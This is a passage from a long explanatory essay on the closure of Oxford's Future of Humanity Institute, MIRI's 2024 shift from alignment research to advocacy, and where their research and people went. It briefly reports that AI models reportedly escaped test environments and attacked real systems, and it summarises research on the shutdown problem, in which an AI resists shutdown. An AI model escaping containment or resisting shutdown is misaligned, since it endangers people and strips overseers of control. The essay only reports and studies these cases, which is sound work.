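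The fundraiser brought in a little over half of that. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching funds. More than two-thirds of the donors' money arrived on or after Christmas Day. In January 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to make up the shortfall. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had also paid for FHI's largest grants, gave $10 million.

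| Date | Reserves | Yearly spending | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $16 million | $6.5–7 million | 2.3–2.5 years |
| End of 2025, without the fundraiser | $10 million | $8–10 million | 1–1.3 years |
| After the gifts of early 2026 | about $26 million | $8–10 million | 2.6–3.3 years |
| End of 2026, after spending $8 million | about $18 million | $8–10 million | 1.8–2.3 years |

The last two rows are estimates that add the fundraiser and the two large gifts to the expected $10 million. They exclude investment returns and any other donations in 2026. MIRI says its reserves "roughly tripled", so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

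MIRI would have reached its two-year target without Moskovitz's money, because the fundraiser and the anonymous gift together came to $6.3 million. His money mainly lets it hire and start larger projects. But if MIRI uses the money to grow, its annual costs will rise. Another fundraiser that raised as much as the last one would cover less than half of an $8 million budget. MIRI can therefore pay for its work for now, but it will eventually need more large gifts or a smaller budget.

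### Did the old donors stay?

In a 2024 update, MIRI worried that people who had paid for alignment research would not pay for advocacy. It also saw reasons for hope, because the case for the new strategy was simpler and more people had heard of the danger. When a reader asked why donors should choose MIRI over similar groups, an employee replied that donors could reasonably wait until MIRI made a proper appeal.

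MIRI counted 155 returning donors to that appeal, who gave 62% of the $1.8 million, and 195 new ones, who gave the rest. On average, a returning donor gave about $7,200 and a new one about $3,500. "Returning" covers everyone who had ever given to MIRI, including people who first gave after the change of strategy. The figures also don't show how many past donors didn't give this time, or whether the strategy was the reason. MIRI mentions that cryptocurrency prices fell in late 2025, which may have reduced gifts from cryptocurrency holders, who had been generous in the past.

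Support from the large funders has also been mixed. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $15.9 million in total from Open Philanthropy, which had already given almost $15 million by June 2022 and so seems to have given little after that. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total rose from nearly $900,000 to about $3.4 million over a similar period, partly through the matching grant. Moskovitz had helped to fund MIRI's mathematical research through Open Philanthropy, so his gift is the best evidence that a major backer of that research would support MIRI's new work.

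MIRI's way of working may make it especially dependent on donors like him. When discussing the 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee said it wanted money from people who would let it try odd projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. That suits a rich donor who trusts MIRI's leaders, but it is much less attractive to funders who compare charities by their measurable results.

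### Has the strategy worked?

MIRI has not achieved the worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development that it made its aim in 2024. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who sympathises with its concerns, told an online forum that the Senate had had "no serious discussion" of the threat.

There are some signs of progress short of that. MIRI reports that several members of Congress said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, and that its meetings with policymakers had become more productive. It doesn't name these members or describe anything they did differently, and politicians have reason to be polite to the people they meet. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence, and wrote in the same post that it still needed somebody to measure which of its messages worked.

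MIRI says that surveys taken before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard showed that it changed the audience's views of extinction risk. This is more direct evidence that his arguments can persuade people, but the audience had chosen to attend, and the change may not have lasted.

In 2026, people inside the AI companies also became more willing to discuss slowing down. In June, MIRI reported, Anthropic supported being able to slow or pause frontier development temporarily so that society and alignment research could catch up. Later that year, chief executives and more than a thousand employees of AI companies called for a possible slowdown. MIRI had been asking for a halt since 2023, but none of these events shows that its campaign caused them.

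A series of incidents involving rogue AI could also have alarmed the companies' staff, even if nobody at MIRI had written a book. According to Exame, models had escaped from test environments and attacked real systems. MIRI mentioned the incidents in its autumn newsletter, along with the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, when it described how the global conversation had begun. If MIRI did influence some of the staff, it may have been through Yudkowsky's much older writing, which would be a success for its earlier work and not for the new strategy. The demands also differ greatly, since Anthropic wanted the option of a temporary pause, whereas MIRI wants a worldwide halt that might last for decades.

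The governance team's work is even harder to judge, because it is partly preparation for a crisis that has not happened. Soares told Exame that governments often reach international agreements quickly once a crisis begins. If so, a detailed draft agreement could save time, even though hardly any government would consider signing it today. It could also be useless if the technology has changed too much by then or governments prefer their own plan.

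## What happened to the people who worked there?

Many of FHI's staff left before the institute closed, some by choice and others when their contracts ended during the freeze. The best-known researchers soon had new jobs, but much less is known about what happened to the administrators, junior researchers and doctoral students. MIRI ended its agent foundations team in June 2024, and more than a month later at least one of the team's researchers still had neither a job nor a grant.

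### Who could accept a short contract?

FHI's contracts lasted two or three years, and it extended only about 30% of them. This insecurity let FHI take chances on unusual people, and Sandberg thinks it also attracted people who loved the work and put off careerists.

The philosopher Richard Chappell disputed the point about careerists after the closure. He accepted short contracts for trying out untested junior researchers, but said that mid-career academics, especially those with families, would hardly ever give up a permanent post for a few years at FHI, however much they loved the work. He thought it unfair to call them careerists. Another reader of Sandberg's report added that short contracts probably damage many people's mental health, because people on them have to worry about finding a new job, or even a new career, within a couple of years. This reader suggested that future institutes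 might do better outside a university, where they could offer reasonable job security.

Sandberg's other advice supports the critics. He writes that research on unfashionable questions needs a long view, and that long-term funding is therefore worth more than big funding. By the same reasoning, a researcher with two years left on a contract has good reason to avoid a project that will take five years to produce results.

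Sandberg worked at FHI for 18 years, and Bostrom and Ord also stayed until the end. They could provide continuity while younger people came and went, so this arrangement may have worked well as long as FHI could keep recruiting.

It is hard to tell how many good candidates the contracts put off, because there is no record of people who never applied. Sandberg complains that Oxford's rules also prevented FHI from hiring people without a conventional academic background, which sometimes kept it from hiring members of under-represented groups.

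### How a freeze empties such an institute

An institute with 40 staff that hires nobody new and renews 30% of its contracts would have 12 people left after one contract period and about 4 after two. If it renewed 60%, it would have 24 after one period and about 14 after two. These figures are illustrative, not FHI's record. FHI probably wanted to extend more contracts once the hiring freeze began, since it could no longer replace a researcher who fitted only moderately well. Neither Sandberg nor Ough reports whether the Faculty allowed this.

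The freeze probably also changed who left. In normal years, FHI could let go of the people who fit least well and replace them. During the freeze, the people with the best prospects elsewhere had the most reason to leave early, and FHI could not replace them. Sandberg writes that the institute lost its lead researchers and, above all, a promising and diverse group of junior ones.

### What the workload did to the administrators

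Bostrom paid tribute to FHI's administrators in Sandberg's report. He recalled Andrew Snyder-Beattie working through his inbox in timed bursts at weekends, and Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate, volunteering for the lowest-level office tasks. He also wrote that Tanya Singh worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks on end. Ough says only that she sometimes worked 22-hour days, which is easier to believe, but Flynn, who was there at the time, insists that the figures are not an exaggeration.

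Flynn thanked his former colleagues after the closure but warned others not to copy them. He wrote that their sacrifices had terrible consequences for their physical and mental health, family lives and sometimes careers. He had handled the grant that took 308 emails. He still believes the sacrifices achieved something, because they kept FHI going until its ideas had spread to other organisations.

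Flynn understandably gives no details of anyone's illness or lost career, so outsiders can't judge how many people suffered or how badly. His account is still good evidence that people were harmed. He admired these colleagues and blamed Oxford for FHI's closure, so he had no reason to make the institute look like a bad place to work.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had left FHI in 2015, agreed with Flynn. He added that FHI praised people for working extremely long hours when it should have fixed an obviously dysfunctional situation, and that this was one of his reasons for leaving. He accepts that a solution may have been impossible by the time of the freeze, but thinks FHI could have found one while he worked there.

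His criticism explains how the problem could last so long. As long as somebody stayed up to finish the paperwork, FHI could put off changing how it worked, and the Faculty may not have noticed how much effort its procedures required. The arrangement depended on a few people who could not keep doing this work indefinitely.

Ough writes that some of the staff could have earned huge corporate salaries or taken prestigious research jobs elsewhere. According to Sandberg, most of FHI's really successful administrators also joined the research discussions and helped write papers. That probably made the job more attractive and may have made people more willing to accept the hours.

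### Years in limbo

In 2022 FHI's staff lost the ability to update the institute's website. By autumn, its seminars and social evenings were becoming rarer. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that it "felt like FHI was dying a slow death".

When the university suspended Bostrom in 2023, it would not discuss the institute's future with his staff. Those whose contracts were running out had to decide whether to look for another job without knowing if FHI would still exist when their contracts ended.

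The Faculty announced late that year that it would not renew the remaining contracts. But Hammond first heard that the institute itself was closing from a university IT worker, who interrupted him at his desk in Trajan House in March 2024 and told him he would have to return his computer. Hammond told Ough that he wasn't even surprised to hear it from "the IT guy", because it was typical of how the university was communicating by then. Bostrom was working on a book in an Alpine chalet at the time. After Hammond and his colleagues left, university staff forbade the building's other tenants to use the empty room.

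This is one person's experience, and other people may have received proper notice. Hammond also says he is mostly grateful for his time at FHI. The Faculty's announcement concerned staff contracts, so perhaps nobody thought to write to everyone who had a desk there. But the closure was certain enough that someone started collecting the computers before anyone had told Hammond about it.

### What the law gave them

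British law treats letting an employee's fixed-term contract run out as a dismissal. In 2024, an employee with at least two years' service could challenge a non-renewal as unfair under the Employment Rights Act 1996. The employer then had to show that it had a fair reason and had followed a reasonable procedure. Closing the institute where somebody works is normally a fair reason, because the job no longer exists. The employer would still be expected to consult the employee and consider whether it had another suitable post.

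Employees who lost their jobs in this way could also claim statutory redundancy pay after two years of service. For somebody aged between 22 and 40, this was one week's pay for each full year worked, up to a weekly limit. A researcher in their thirties who left at the end of a three-year contract could claim three weeks' pay. An employer may offer more, but the legal minimum would not have covered a long search for an academic job.

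Under regulations from 2002, an employee who had spent four years on successive fixed-term contracts normally became permanent, unless the employer could justify another fixed term. Universities often argue that temporary funding justifies one. Some FHI staff had been there for far more than four years, but neither Sandberg nor Ough reports whether any of them were permanent. Ough doesn't mention any legal claims by former staff.

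So the law would probably not have saved the institute. At best, it could have given some of the staff a better explanation, a little money or another job at Oxford.

### Where FHI's people went

| Person or group | How they left FHI | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Chose to leave in 2015 | Ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge |
| AI governance team | Chose to leave together in 2021 | Centre for the Governance of AI |
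| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Resigned in August 2021 | Not reported by Ough |
| Tanya Singh | Left in June 2022 | Not reported by Ough |
| Nick Bostrom | Stayed until the closure | Macrostrategy Research Initiative |
| Toby Ord | Stayed until the closure | AI governance at the Oxford Martin School |
| Anders Sandberg | Stayed until the closure | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research |
| Stuart Armstrong | Not reported by Ough | Co-founded a start-up that works on safe AI |
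| Eric Drexler | Not reported by Ough | AI governance and strategy |

Nobody in the table is known to have lost a job for misconduct. The three who stayed until the closure count as non-renewals, because the Faculty's announcement covered all the remaining staff. Singh's departure is harder to classify because she seems to have left by choice, but had been working hours that few people could keep up.

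Ord left the Faculty but stayed at Oxford, moving to the School that had paid for FHI's first years. His new job is the most revealing, because the university was evidently still willing to employ at least one of FHI's senior researchers to work on AI, as long as the Faculty was not responsible for him.

Bostrom's new organisation became a registered company in August 2023, before FHI closed, with Toby Newberry, who had worked at FHI, as its director. Oxford cleared Bostrom that month, and the Faculty had not yet announced that it would let the last contracts end. The company may have been a precaution, but it suggests that people close to Bostrom already doubted that FHI would survive.

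Some people had left long before the crisis and done well. Jan Leike, who worked on AI safety at FHI, became head of alignment at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Katja Grace helped to start a survey project at FHI that became AI Impacts, an organisation that gathers expert forecasts about AI. FHI had always expected most of its researchers to move on, so careers like these are partly a sign that its short contracts worked as intended.

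Much less is recorded about everyone else. Sandberg writes that the junior researchers have gone on to "great things", and Ough writes that former staff now work for leading AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, but neither gives numbers. The doctoral students came from departments across Oxford, including law, engineering and zoology, and FHI helped to pay for their degrees. They could presumably finish in those departments, but Sandberg doesn't say whether their scholarships continued.

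The five senior researchers at the bottom of the table are only an eighth of FHI's peak staff of about 40, and a much smaller share of everyone who worked there. They were also unusually employable. Bostrom and Ord had written widely read books, and Drexler was already famous for his work on nanotechnology when he joined FHI. A research scholar who lost a post in 2021 and left research would probably not appear in either man's account. We therefore know that FHI's most prominent researchers did well after leaving, but not how a typical member of staff fared.

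### The end of MIRI's agent foundations team

MIRI announced in its newsletter of 14 June 2024 that the agent foundations team, including the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. It explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and "sponsored" the team, had since lost confidence that such work would produce significant results in time and had turned to other priorities.

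MIRI's leaders had considered having the team change its research focus or become an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. As sponsor, MIRI would have received and managed donations for the group, which would have depended on money given specifically for its work. MIRI already had a similar arrangement with AI Impacts. The newsletter does not explain why MIRI rejected these options and says only that MIRI decided that "parting ways made the most sense".

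Abram Demski, one of the researchers, had worked with Garrabrant on "Embedded Agency", a well-known series about agents that are part of the world they have to reason about. He described the same event less gently in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), writing on 8 August that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By then he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding.

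Demski was applying for jobs and grants because MIRI had ended his position. In ordinary terms this was a layoff, although "parting ways" could suggest that both sides wanted to separate. He and his colleagues seem to have had a chance to argue against the decision, and he writes that engaging with it took up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

The discussions had therefore probably begun well before the public heard about them. In January MIRI wrote that it was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team. In the April newsletter, Stewart still wrote that MIRI was supporting "various technical research programs". Both statements may have been accurate, since MIRI had other research and was recruiting for its new governance team. But readers could not have guessed from them that the members of MIRI's best-known research group were about to lose their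 jobs.

The team left because MIRI no longer wanted to spend money on this kind of research, not because it lacked money. MIRI still had its $16 million in reserves at the end of 2024, partly because it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well. One commenter on Demski's post estimated that $10,000 a month would pay for a full-time alignment researcher. At that price, keeping Demski for another year would have used less than 1% of the reserves. MIRI was also growing, and it announced a new operations hire in the same newsletter as the team's departure.

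Neither MIRI nor Demski mentions severance pay, so it is unclear how long the researchers could manage without a new income. Demski asked readers to support him through Patreon, a website where people pledge monthly payments. One commenter chose the $50 tier because it was the highest available, and another person soon took a new $500 tier. Reaching $10,000 a month would take twenty people at $500 or two hundred at $50. Demski did not expect Patreon to become his main source of income.

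Demski did not plan to change his subject. Several people, including some at MIRI, had advised him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing. MIRI's leaders could believe that agent foundations had little chance of succeeding in time and still think it was the best use of his skills.

He did want to work more openly. MIRI's secrecy had left him feeling somewhat burned out. The researchers had always assumed that a good enough discovery would lead to something, but he had never understood what. He also thought secret research was slower because it got less feedback, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. He hoped to publish more and to hold some of his research calls in public, but said this might depend on his next employer.

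Demski's post describes his situation only as of August 2024. It does not show whether the other team members were also struggling, or whether any of them had been glad to become independent.

### How many researchers did MIRI lose?

MIRI's updates do not give the number of researchers who left. The June newsletter names only Garrabrant, and Demski's post names one more person. The 2024 end-of-year update does not give the number of researchers at MIRI before or after the departures.

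MIRI had already shrunk by then. Its team was largest in 2020 and had been scaled back by 2022, according to its 2025 fundraising post. Some staff of the failed 2017 programme left in that period, but MIRI did not publish their names or number. It often told researchers and engineers who didn't fit its narrow needs to apply to Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, which it had helped provide with office space.

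A total would also be misleading unless it separated alignment from governance, because MIRI counts both as research. Peter Barnett, one of the governance team's first two members, had recently co-written a report for MIRI on why powerful AI is likely to be misaligned, so at least one researcher moved to the new work instead of leaving. If the governance team grew as planned, MIRI could have ended 2024 with as many researchers as before but far fewer working on alignment.

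After MIRI had stopped funding its agent foundations team, an employee who discussed the 2025 fundraiser gave a personal opinion of the team's work, calling the team a "slam dunk" for its time and saying that many of its ideas had become fundamental to how people in AI discuss agency. The employee thought the research push that failed around 2020 had been a reasonable bet but had produced essentially nothing.

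The same employee compared MIRI to the ship of Theseus, a philosophical puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one until none of the originals are left. At the end of 2025, MIRI still supported what it called "a small amount" of alignment research by its own staff but did not say how many people were doing it.

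## Did the research continue elsewhere?

Most of FHI's research continued after the institute closed. AI governance, technical AI safety and biosecurity have dedicated organisations, and a new nonprofit works on digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences or interests. Macrostrategy, the study of how present actions shape the long-term future, has fared worse. Bostrom still works on it, but Oxford's other institute for such questions closed in 2025. Agent foundations research continues outside MIRI, mostly funded by small grants. Nobody seems to have created another institute like FHI, where people from many disciplines could choose their own questions.

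### AI governance

The closure did little harm to research on AI governance, because FHI's governance team had already become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2024 Sandberg described a network of think tanks and research institutes around the world. A survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace led in 2017 was followed up in 2022 and 2023, when respondents expected human-level AI sooner than before.

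Some of this research continues at the Oxford Martin School, where Ord now works. Governments often decide which AI systems to regulate by how much computing power was used to train them. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord pointed out that developers can also improve a trained model by giving it more computing time before it answers, which isn't covered by limits on training.

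MIRI has also moved into AI governance. In 2021 Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control, for lessons about AI. In its draft agreement of November 2025, MIRI tries to design a system of international control for AI chips and research.

### Technical AI safety

Much of this work now happens inside AI companies. After leaving FHI, Jan Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. Ough writes that every major language model now relies on this method. Owain Evans and two of FHI's research scholars built a test of models' truthfulness that developers were still using in 2024.

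FHI's more theoretical work continued for a while in Oxford at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which studied how to do the most good. The philosopher Elliott Thornley worked there on the shutdown problem, which researchers from MIRI and FHI had described in 2015. In this problem, an AI resists or provokes its own shutdown, depending on how much it values being shut down.

Instead of looking for a value that prevents both, Thornley wants an AI with no preference between a shorter and a longer run. It should do its task as well as possible for whatever time it has, but have no reason to spend effort on changing how long that is.

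In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to behave this way. The agents moved around a small grid, collected coins and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The researchers reduced the reward whenever an agent kept choosing the same length of run. The agents learned to vary the length at random and still collect many of the coins available for each length. This was progress on a problem that had looked stuck, but an agent on a grid can't form plans to deceive its operators, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work on a system that can.

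### Biosecurity

FHI's biosecurity team worried that new biotechnology would let many more people create dangerous pathogens. It also studied information hazards, meaning true information that can do harm, such as instructions for making a virus deadlier.

This became a practical problem for Wittmann and colleagues, a Microsoft-led team that published its results in *Science* in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is ordering something dangerous. The team used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins in thousands of ways and found that the software missed many of the new versions. The software's makers then improved it, although it still missed some.

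Publishing every detail would have helped anyone who wanted to evade the checks, so the team gave the sensitive data to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva that decides who may see it. The nonprofit's first executive director, Piers Millett, had co-written FHI's 2019 paper on information hazards in biotechnology, so the link between FHI's theory and this practical work is fairly direct.

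### Digital minds

FHI began its digital minds programme in its last years, under the philosopher Robert Long. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Long and many co-authors proposed a way to assess whether an AI might be conscious. They identified the features that each leading neuroscientific theory of consciousness requires, and checked existing systems for them. They found no strong candidate for consciousness, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one.

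GPI then did much of the research. Its 2025 papers include a survey of experts on when digital minds might arrive and a comparison of what AI researchers and the public believe about subjective experience in AI. Butlin also co-wrote principles for responsible consciousness research.

Research on the welfare of AI systems continued after GPI closed, because Long had by then co-founded Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies it. In 2025 Eleos interviewed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 before its release. Eleos warned that a model's statements about its own feelings are weak evidence, partly because the model is trained on human writing. The work continued even though FHI's programme was young and had begun when the institute could rarely hire anyone.

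### Macrostrategy

Sandberg describes macrostrategy as a search for "crucial considerations", facts or arguments that would change what people should do, like discovering that they have been holding the map upside down. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, an early example, concluded that reducing existential risk matters much more than avoiding delays in technological development.

His 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* comes closer to the opposite conclusion, because he mostly considers people who are already alive. International Business Times UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* describes the main steps of the argument. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If superintelligent AI led to medicine that kept everyone's risk at that level, people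 could expect to live about 1,400 more years (1/0.0007). People who die before the medicine arrives would miss all of those extra years.

If 1% of people died in each year of waiting (an invented figure), another year of safety research would be worth the wait for people alive today only if it cut the chance of catastrophe by roughly one percentage point. Somebody who also counts all future generations would wait much longer for a much smaller reduction. Under some assumptions, the best course in Bostrom's models is to develop advanced AI quickly and pause before fully deploying it. MIRI wants to halt development itself, possibly for decades, so the founders of the two institutes now give quite different advice.

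GPI had also tested FHI's ideas, often critically. FHI researchers had argued that people underestimate the likelihood of some catastrophes because a sufficiently bad one would have left nobody alive to observe it. They called this effect the "anthropic shadow". In 2024, Teruji Thomas of GPI argued that it does not bias estimates in the way they had claimed.

David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), also from GPI, challenged a more central claim. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise the figure to five. The gain is only one century for any constant risk, because the danger returns in the next century. Assuming each century is equally valuable, preventing extinction now has astronomical value only if the risk later falls a great deal.

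The claim that existential risk will fall is called the time of perils hypothesis. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) discusses it. The paper came from the Mimir Center, a research project in Stockholm that Sandberg joined after FHI. Macrostrategy has therefore continued to produce new ideas and good objections to old ones, although GPI, where philosophers published many of those objections, has closed.

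### Agent foundations

Agent foundations research continues, but much less securely than when MIRI paid a team to do it. MIRI still supports a little alignment research by its own staff, and Thornley's work on shutdown belongs at least partly to the same tradition.

New researchers have also entered the field. In 2024 Alex Altair ran an agent foundations fellowship with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement. One of the fellows, Alfred Harwood, wrote an explanation of the good regulator theorem, an old result about when a system's controller must in some sense contain a model of that system. In March 2025 researchers met at Carnegie Mellon University for a conference on agent foundations.

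These fellowships and conferences suggest that some research continues, but they last only months or days, while MIRI's former team had worked on its problems for years. Steadier funding would make little difference if Soares and Yudkowsky are right that the research won't succeed in time. If they are wrong, short grants are a poor way to fund mathematics that might need a decade.

### Has anyone built another FHI?

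In 2024 a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* thought GPI was the closest thing to FHI left at Oxford, and doubted that the university's Institute for Ethics in AI did the same sort of research. GPI was never a full replacement, since it covered only philosophy, economics and psychology and worked from published research agendas. It closed at the end of July 2025. In its own history, GPI gives no reason for closing but says that a community of interested researchers will continue many of its projects.

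The Mimir Center had a wider but fixed list of subjects. *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, lists six, including the management of space, social collapse, relations between humans and animals, and emulated minds (copies of human minds that run on computers). The centre may already be near its end. In the institute's *Karim Jebari*, the centre's leader writes that he has "recently led" the project, although he is still developing an educational board game for policymakers within it. Sandberg can continue without the centre, because the institute's *Anders Sandberg* lists his work on the very long-term future as part of the institute's own research.

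Bostrom's Macrostrategy Research Initiative is the successor in name. His *Curriculum Vitae* calls him its founder and principal researcher, and his press page, *Media resources and contact information*, now calls him its director of research. Companies House's *MACROSTRATEGY RESEARCH INITIATIVE LIMITED* lists one officer, the director Toby Newberry. The British register doesn't list employees, so others may work there. But Bostrom's CV and press page mention no research team, and the known output is mostly his own papers. The initiative may simply be a way for him to keep working undisturbed.

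Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford, is probably the existing organization most like FHI. In its 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI research scholar, argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that people should already prepare for the resulting problems, such as new weapons, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space. FHI could easily have published this paper, but Forethought's questions all start from advanced AI, whereas FHI's researchers could also study insurance, aliens or the ethics of love drugs.

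| Organisation | Unrestricted time | Many disciplines | No fixed agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI before the freeze | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| GPI, closed in 2025 | Less, with more emphasis on academic journals | Three | No |
| Mimir Center | Not known | Yes | No, six themes |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | For Bostrom | Not known | Apparently |
| Forethought | Probably | Yes | No, advanced AI |

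### Was the closure a loss?

Flynn, the former FHI administrator, wrote after the closure that FHI's mission "is safe now", because dozens of organisations and thousands of people are carrying it on. He thinks the mission was at risk in the early years, when FHI was mostly alone and its ideas could have died with it. Bostrom wrote on his website that FHI had basically served its purpose, since this kind of research now has much broader support. FHI's closing statement lists AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and academic centres that work on the institute's old topics.

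For AI governance, AI safety and biosecurity, they seem to be right. But FHI had already found these topics, and its unusual talent was for finding new ones. Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse: it took a neglected topic, showed that progress was possible, attracted people to it and then moved on to the next. An organisation that grew out of one of those topics has little reason to look for another.

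A fixed agenda might have prevented *Superintelligence*, which began as one chapter of a more general book. A researcher with a grant for the original plan might have had to cut the chapter down.

However, FHI never had complete freedom. In its early years it did less relevant work to pay the bills, yet it still found important topics. Sandberg credits outside associates with most of the field-building on many of those topics. A loose network of such people could find the next neglected topic without an institute.

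FHI started the digital minds programme in its last years, during the freeze, so it could still open a new field even as it shrank. This counts against the argument that the freeze had done the main damage and left little to lose by 2024. It also supports Sandberg's view that FHI closed before its time and could have achieved far more.

Sandberg doesn't think FHI should have lasted for ever, though. In his personal post about the closure, he describes movements that succeed one another like species in an ecosystem: transhumanism led to rationalism, which led to effective altruism, and each took in people who might once have joined the one before. He is glad that FHI never became an organisation that exists only to keep itself going. A friend suggested to him that people should close every organisation after 20 years, then recreate it if it is still useful. FHI lasted almost 19 years, and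 nobody has recreated it.

Ord came close to predicting this in his speech at the staff's farewell, when he said that perhaps nothing would replace FHI's particular kind of organisation, and that perhaps this was all right. Another member, whom Sandberg quotes, doubts that anyone could copy FHI by reproducing its structure, because it depended on rare people and an unusual intellectual culture. That culture has since spread, so a founder today would have more suitable people to choose from than Bostrom had in 2005.

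Sandberg advises anyone who wants to start a successor to FHI to begin by asking which important topics it should study. These would probably not be the topics on FHI's old list. Very few people were paid to think about superintelligence in 2005, but many are now, so an institute with FHI's purpose would have to look for topics that still sound strange.

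## What made these institutes fragile?

FHI was fragile because the Faculty could stop it from hiring while its researchers' short contracts kept running out. MIRI's research was fragile because it depended on the leaders' belief that the work could succeed in time. Both institutes also relied heavily on their founders and on a few rich donors, and FHI stayed informal for too long as it grew. These other weaknesses made trouble harder to survive, but there is less evidence that they caused FHI's closure or MIRI's change of strategy in 2024.

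FHI closed, while MIRI survived but largely gave up the research it was known for. These outcomes need not have the same cause.

### Neither institute ran out of money

FHI closed with much of its largest grant unspent, unlike the many research groups that close because they can't pay their staff. MIRI gave up on its main research programme in December 2020, then took in $25.6 million in 2021, about four times what donors had given it the year before. When it ended its agent foundations team in 2024, it had enough money in reserve to operate for about two more years.

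FHI had been much shorter of money in its early years, but it survived them and closed after its income had multiplied.

The large grants may even have made FHI more fragile, because it could spend most of the money only by hiring more people, and only Oxford could employ them.

### A host that controls hiring and spending

The management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik studied this kind of problem in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Their theory, resource dependence, starts from the fact that no organisation produces everything it needs, so whoever supplies the rest can make demands in return. The supplier's power depends on how badly the organisation needs the resource, how freely the supplier can withhold it, and how hard it would be to get elsewhere.

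By this measure, the Faculty had great power over FHI. FHI could do little without new researchers, the Faculty could refuse to appoint them, and FHI never found another institution to employ them. Open Philanthropy also had great power over FHI, but it wanted FHI to grow.

More money could not make up for the missing appointments. An institute like FHI can hire only researchers whom it can pay and its host will employ. If FHI could pay 60 people but the Faculty would employ only 20, doubling FHI's income would still leave it with 20. In that position, Open Philanthropy could help FHI more by persuading the vice-chancellor to allow more appointments than by giving it another grant.

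The balance of power between FHI and the Faculty also depended on what each could offer the other. The Faculty needed people to teach philosophy and publish in philosophy journals, but FHI's researchers did not have to teach and often published elsewhere. The university may have kept part of FHI's grants to cover its own costs, though neither Sandberg nor Ough reports how much. Unless the sum was large, the Faculty could manage without FHI far more easily than FHI could manage without it.

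Pfeffer and Salancik describe several ways out of such a position, including finding another supplier and recruiting allies with influence over the current one. FHI tried the first by approaching the Faculty of Physics and the second by asking Open Philanthropy to speak to the vice-chancellor. By then it had little to bargain with, because the Faculty of Philosophy had already frozen FHI's hiring or was about to.

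Resource dependence explains how the Faculty could close FHI, but not why it wanted to. One clue comes from a commenter in the EA Forum discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, who had advised a review of FHI's position within Oxford. The review considered various options for the institute. The commenter wrote that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" and that the review took place before the scandal over Bostrom's email. So people were discussing before 2023 whether FHI should stay in its existing position, although the commenter doesn't say who ordered the review or what it recommended.

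This cause does not apply to MIRI, which has no host. Its own board controls its appointments and its money.

### Short contracts

FHI's short contracts threatened its survival only once the Faculty froze hiring, 15 years after the institute was founded. The contracts and the freeze were much more harmful together than either would have been alone.

There is no sign that fixed-term contracts mattered at MIRI, but its researchers had no more job security without them. In California, where MIRI has its office, an employer can normally end a job at any time without giving a reason. The agent foundations researchers had known for some time that their jobs were in doubt, but someone on a two-year contract at FHI at least knew when it would end.

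### Dependence on a founder

FHI depended on Bostrom for its ideas, its reputation and its dealings with Oxford. Ough reports that Bostrom kept a number on one of the office whiteboards for how well FHI was doing, and often updated it at night when nobody else was there. The number rose over the years and fell after setbacks. Bostrom told Ough that his method for setting the number was "shrouded in mystery". He was probably joking, but FHI had few formal procedures, so its sense of direction depended largely on him.

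Bostrom was the only director FHI ever had. When he was suspended in 2023, Oxford refused to discuss the institute's future with anyone else. With a deputy whom the university recognised, FHI could at least have kept negotiating.

MIRI also depended on its founder, though less for everyday management. Bourgon took over from Soares as its head in 2023 without any apparent crisis. Yudkowsky and Soares were much harder to replace as judges of which research was worth doing. They had sponsored the agent foundations team, and when they lost confidence in its work, nobody else at MIRI had both the authority and the conviction to keep the team.

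### Dependence on a few donors

Both institutes got much of their money from a few sources, and each institute's largest source was Open Philanthropy or its funder, Moskovitz. If the Moskovitz family changed its mind, several institutes could lose their main income in the same year.

But no such change explains either case. Open Philanthropy was still trying to help FHI when the Faculty stopped it from hiring. Open Philanthropy seems to have given MIRI little after 2022, and MIRI relied on its savings until Moskovitz gave it $10 million in 2026. MIRI's leaders had lost faith in their main research programme well before those lean years.

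### An informal structure

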